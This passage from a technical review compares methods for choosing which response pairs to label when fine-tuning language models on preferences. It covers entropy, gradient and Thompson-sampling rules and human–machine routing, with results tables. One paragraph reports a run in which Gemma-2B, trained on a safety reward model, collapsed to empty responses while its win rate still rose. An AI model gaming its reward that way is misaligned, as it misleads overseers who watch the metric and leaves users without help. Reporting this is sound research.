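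Their active rule first picks the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that they are the least predictable. It then picks the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest difference in implied reward. Three reward models of varying quality and three sizes of GPT-5 served as respondents and judges, though not every model was paired with every judge.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and active selection in the other 10. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check that the model had not lost other abilities. The table shows some of the results that differed most, each averaged over repeated runs, usually three.

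| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random / active | Change in accuracy, random / active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 0.55 / 0.76 | −9.55 / +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 0.79 / 0.97 | −12.35 / −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 / 0.66 | +0.48 / +0.71 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 / 0.44 | +1.11 / −9.42 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 0.53 / 0.56 | −9.63 / −9.40 |
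| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 / 0.49 | +0.09 / +0.05 |

The large accuracy losses come from runs in which the model collapsed. In one such run, Gemma-2B learned from Beaver, a reward model for safety, and its responses got shorter. After 300 steps, 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty, and after 500 steps all were. The win rate still rose above 0.70, presumably because an empty response contains nothing harmful, so a developer who watched only the win rate would have thought training was going well.

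Active selection kept Gemma-2B from collapsing on the harmlessness task with both Beaver and DeBERTa, a weaker reward model. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilize fragile training even when it does not make training more efficient. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few runs. With Beaver, the change in accuracy under random selection had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what three runs would give if one lost 28 points and the other two lost nothing.

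Active selection also did not reliably protect against large losses. Random selection lost more than nine points on average in six of the 27 combinations, and active selection did so in three. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa on the instruction task, random selection caused no loss.

Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing queries and updating the model took 180.93 seconds, compared with 8.95 for random selection, so a hundred cycles would take five hours instead of 15 minutes. That is a long delay when a program supplies the answers immediately. It would matter less with people, since the extra 172 seconds are less than half the time that CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators spent on one long comparison.

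### Why both results can hold

The two papers use different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measure their tenfold saving against offline training, while Oh and colleagues' random learner already updates online. Oh and colleagues' experiment therefore corresponds to the last step in Asghari and colleagues' comparison, from online to information-directed, which has no separate figure. Continual updating could account for most of the tenfold saving, in which case the saving would be consistent with little or no gain from query choice.

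The selection rules also measure different things. The entropy of a model's responses measures how much they vary, which is a poor indicator of whether anyone is unsure which is better. For example, a request for a poem can produce sixteen very different poems, all equally good. A large difference in implied reward means that the model can already predict the answer, so asking for it provides little information. Asghari and colleagues' learner would select such a pair only if its heads disagreed.

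A third difference is that DPO trains the language model only on the pairs that the respondent has judged, while Asghari and colleagues use a reward model that also ranks responses nobody has judged. One informative answer can therefore improve the training signal for many other responses. They tried online methods without a reward model but could not make them competitive.

The amount of data may also matter. It differs more between the two papers than model size does, with 200,000 varied prompts in one and 10,000 examples per task in the other. Model size probably does not explain the difference in results. Oh and colleagues suspect that a strong pretrained model needs so little adjustment that random pairs are good enough. If so, larger models should show smaller gains, but the tenfold saving came from a model slightly larger than any of theirs. Neither paper tested its rule in the other's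 system, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributes.

### Choosing pairs by how they would change the model

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compares several selection rules for DPO, and its results support the idea that the choice of rule matters. One earlier method in the comparison favours pairs with a large difference in implied reward, as Oh and colleagues' rule does. It did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that this method becomes less useful during training. At first the model is confidently wrong about some of the pairs with large differences, and correcting it helps. Later it is usually right about such pairs, so the answers only confirm what it already predicts.

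Their own rule uses the gradient g of the implied reward, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to raise the reward of a response. The learner picks the prompt and pair with the largest value of

$$\lVert g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2)\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

where the matrix V records the directions covered by the pairs it has already chosen. This is the same measure of uncertainty as in optimal design, with gradients in place of features. A pair scores well if training on it would push the model in a direction that earlier pairs did not. The learner updates V after every choice, so it can select a whole batch without filling it with near-copies.

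Lin and colleagues tested the learner on summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions, using Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. In each round, it generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs, and selected 50 of those pairs for labeling. The researchers report that models trained this way had higher average rewards than those trained with random selection or two earlier active methods. The exact size of the advantage is hard to judge because the results appear only as curves. In at least one case, the methods had nearly converged by the last round. Lin and colleagues expect smaller differences with larger models or very noisy data.

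A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the answers for each dataset and also scored the results, on 100 prompts per task. The experiment therefore has the same weakness as the one by Asghari and colleagues, because the program that trained the learner also determines its score.

Computing a gradient for every pair requires running the model forwards and then backwards, while Oh and colleagues' scores need only forward runs. A full gradient has one number for each model parameter, so Lin and colleagues compute it for a small set of added parameters and compress the result to 8,192 numbers. Using fewer numbers worsened the results, and using more did not improve them. Lin and colleagues also scale all gradients to the same length, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short responses.

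Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data and then trained both on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Answers to queries that an active learner chose for one model may therefore suit a later model poorly, whereas a random sample at least isn't tailored to the earlier model.

### Pairs with a clear winner

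Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that the best response pairs for training can be ones where it is easy to predict which response will be judged better. They collected responses from 30 language models of different sizes and families. A reward model with an ensemble of heads estimated the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. The learner chose two responses per prompt, and a language model judged which was better. The researchers then used the finished datasets to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

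They proposed two selection rules. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two random estimates of every response's quality from the learner's belief, then picks the best response under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap in quality that is still plausible under the learner's belief. The table compares these rules with others, and its last two columns show the improvement over the untrained starting point.

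| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses judged per prompt | DPO, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that might be best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
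| A large Qwen model's response against a small one's | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise. By that standard, asking about the most uncertain pair was worse than random selection for DPO and no better for the reward model. The two new rules beat random selection in both columns. More than half of DRTS's lead in the DPO column comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model.

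DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected with DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 randomly selected pairs. Reward models needed 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset built without active selection, a much smaller reduction in data. The two methods outperformed existing selection methods on three other sets of prompts as well, the largest with 272,000 prompts.

These results can be reconciled with the principle that predictable answers reveal little about a respondent's preferences, because DPO also uses each pair as an example of good and bad writing. If a respondent picks the better of two similar responses 60 percent of the time, four in ten answers push the model towards the worse response. When one response is excellent and the other poor, the answer reveals little about the respondent's tastes but nearly always pushes the model in the right direction.

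The last row of the table shows the extreme case, a method that asks no one for preferences and assumes that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters writes better responses than one with 0.6 billion. It gave the best DPO result. Much of the benefit for DPO may therefore come from better training pairs rather than better questions. But the method produced by far the worst reward model, and it lost much of its advantage with two alternatives to DPO. It also can't reveal preferences that the two Qwen models don't already reflect.

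Oh and colleagues' rule also favoured large differences, but with little success. One likely reason is that all their candidates came from a single model, so the real differences in quality were smaller and a large predicted difference was more often an error. Thirty different models provide real differences, but they require a lot of computing, since 60,000 prompts with 30 responses each make 1.8 million responses. Melikidze and colleagues say their method saves annotation rather than computing, and suggest that future learners choose which models to run before generating responses.

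### Dividing the questions between people and programs

Because machine answers are cheap, a developer can also have a program answer most of the queries and send only the hard ones to people. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons are hard, and the program errs on 5 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is then 12 percent. If people answer the hard comparisons instead and err on 10 percent of them, the overall error rate falls to 6 percent. At $1.30 per human answer and one cent per program answer, 10,000 comparisons cost about $2,700 this way, compared with $13,000 if people answer them all.

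Hard comparisons are difficult to identify. *RLTHF* (2025) has a language model label all the data, trains a reward model on those labels, and uses the distribution of rewards to find the labels that are probably wrong. People then correct these, and the process repeats. The paper reports that this method removes most of the human work and achieves quality comparable to fully human annotation.

Xu and colleagues' method instead uses inconsistency to help choose which pairs to send to an "oracle", a trusted source of labels. The language model answers each problem several times, and its most frequent answer is treated as the preferred response and its least frequent as the rejected one. If even the most frequent answer is uncommon, the pair can go to the oracle. Because a model can also consistently repeat a wrong answer, the method sends the oracle some consistent pairs too, picking problems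 that least resemble those the model has already solved correctly. The model labels the remaining consistent pairs itself.

After four rounds, accuracy had risen by an average of 13.25 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 8.19 points on harder competition problems. One model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.5 to 43.6 percent. Choosing the pairs to label at random gave 34.6 percent, and the best other active method gave 39.4 percent. On the competition problems, the method was initially behind random selection for the same model, at 8.5 against 11.4 percent after the first round. Both sets of problems have correct answers, so the experiment tests routing on matters of fact rather than taste.

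Xu and colleagues also prove when the model's own labels help. If there are N_o correct oracle labels and N_ai model labels with an error rate of ε, adding the model's labels reduces the shortfall from the best possible performance by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_{ai}\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

With 1,000 oracle labels and 10,000 model labels, the factor is 2.1 if 20 percent of the model's labels are wrong and 1.2 if 40 percent are. The proof requires the errors to be random, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that errors in machine-made labels come mostly from bias. If a model always prefers the longer response, training on 10,000 of its labels will teach that same preference.

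A third option is to try a better model before asking a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) checks whether products in an online shop follow a set of business rules. Its router sends each product to a cheap model, a slower reasoning model or a human reviewer, and tries to minimise errors within separate budgets for reasoning and human review. A small model makes this choice from stored features, so routing takes little time. The same scheme could apply to preference data, but product rules have a ground truth for training the router. For preferences, the developer would first need enough human answers to learn where the models make mistakes.

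### The missing human answers

The four training studies that compare selection rules for preference data (Asghari et al.; Oh et al.; Melikidze et al.; Lin et al.) all used programs rather than people to answer the queries. None reports results from a deployed system. Zhao and Jun's tests used human answers, but people had given them before the learner chose any queries, so its choices could not affect how carefully or consistently they responded.

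Real annotators may differ from simulators in ways that do not average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found systematic inconsistency in two datasets of human judgements. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved the average ratings by 13.2 points. A simulator that adds random errors to a fixed reward can't reproduce systematic inconsistency.

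Disagreement between people would also affect an ensemble of heads. Suppose half of the annotators prefer blunt medical advice and half prefer gentle advice. After enough answers, all the heads would predict 0.5, the variance between them would fall to zero, and the learner would stop querying. Further answers would not change the prediction, but the prediction would not reveal that there are two groups who want different things.

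A large developer could afford a direct test with people. Asghari and colleagues' online and information-directed learners could each collect 20,000 human answers. At $1.30 per answer, the labour would cost about $52,000 in total. New annotators, rather than the simulator, would then compare the two finished models. Both learners update continually, so the comparison would show how much the choice of queries adds when people answer.
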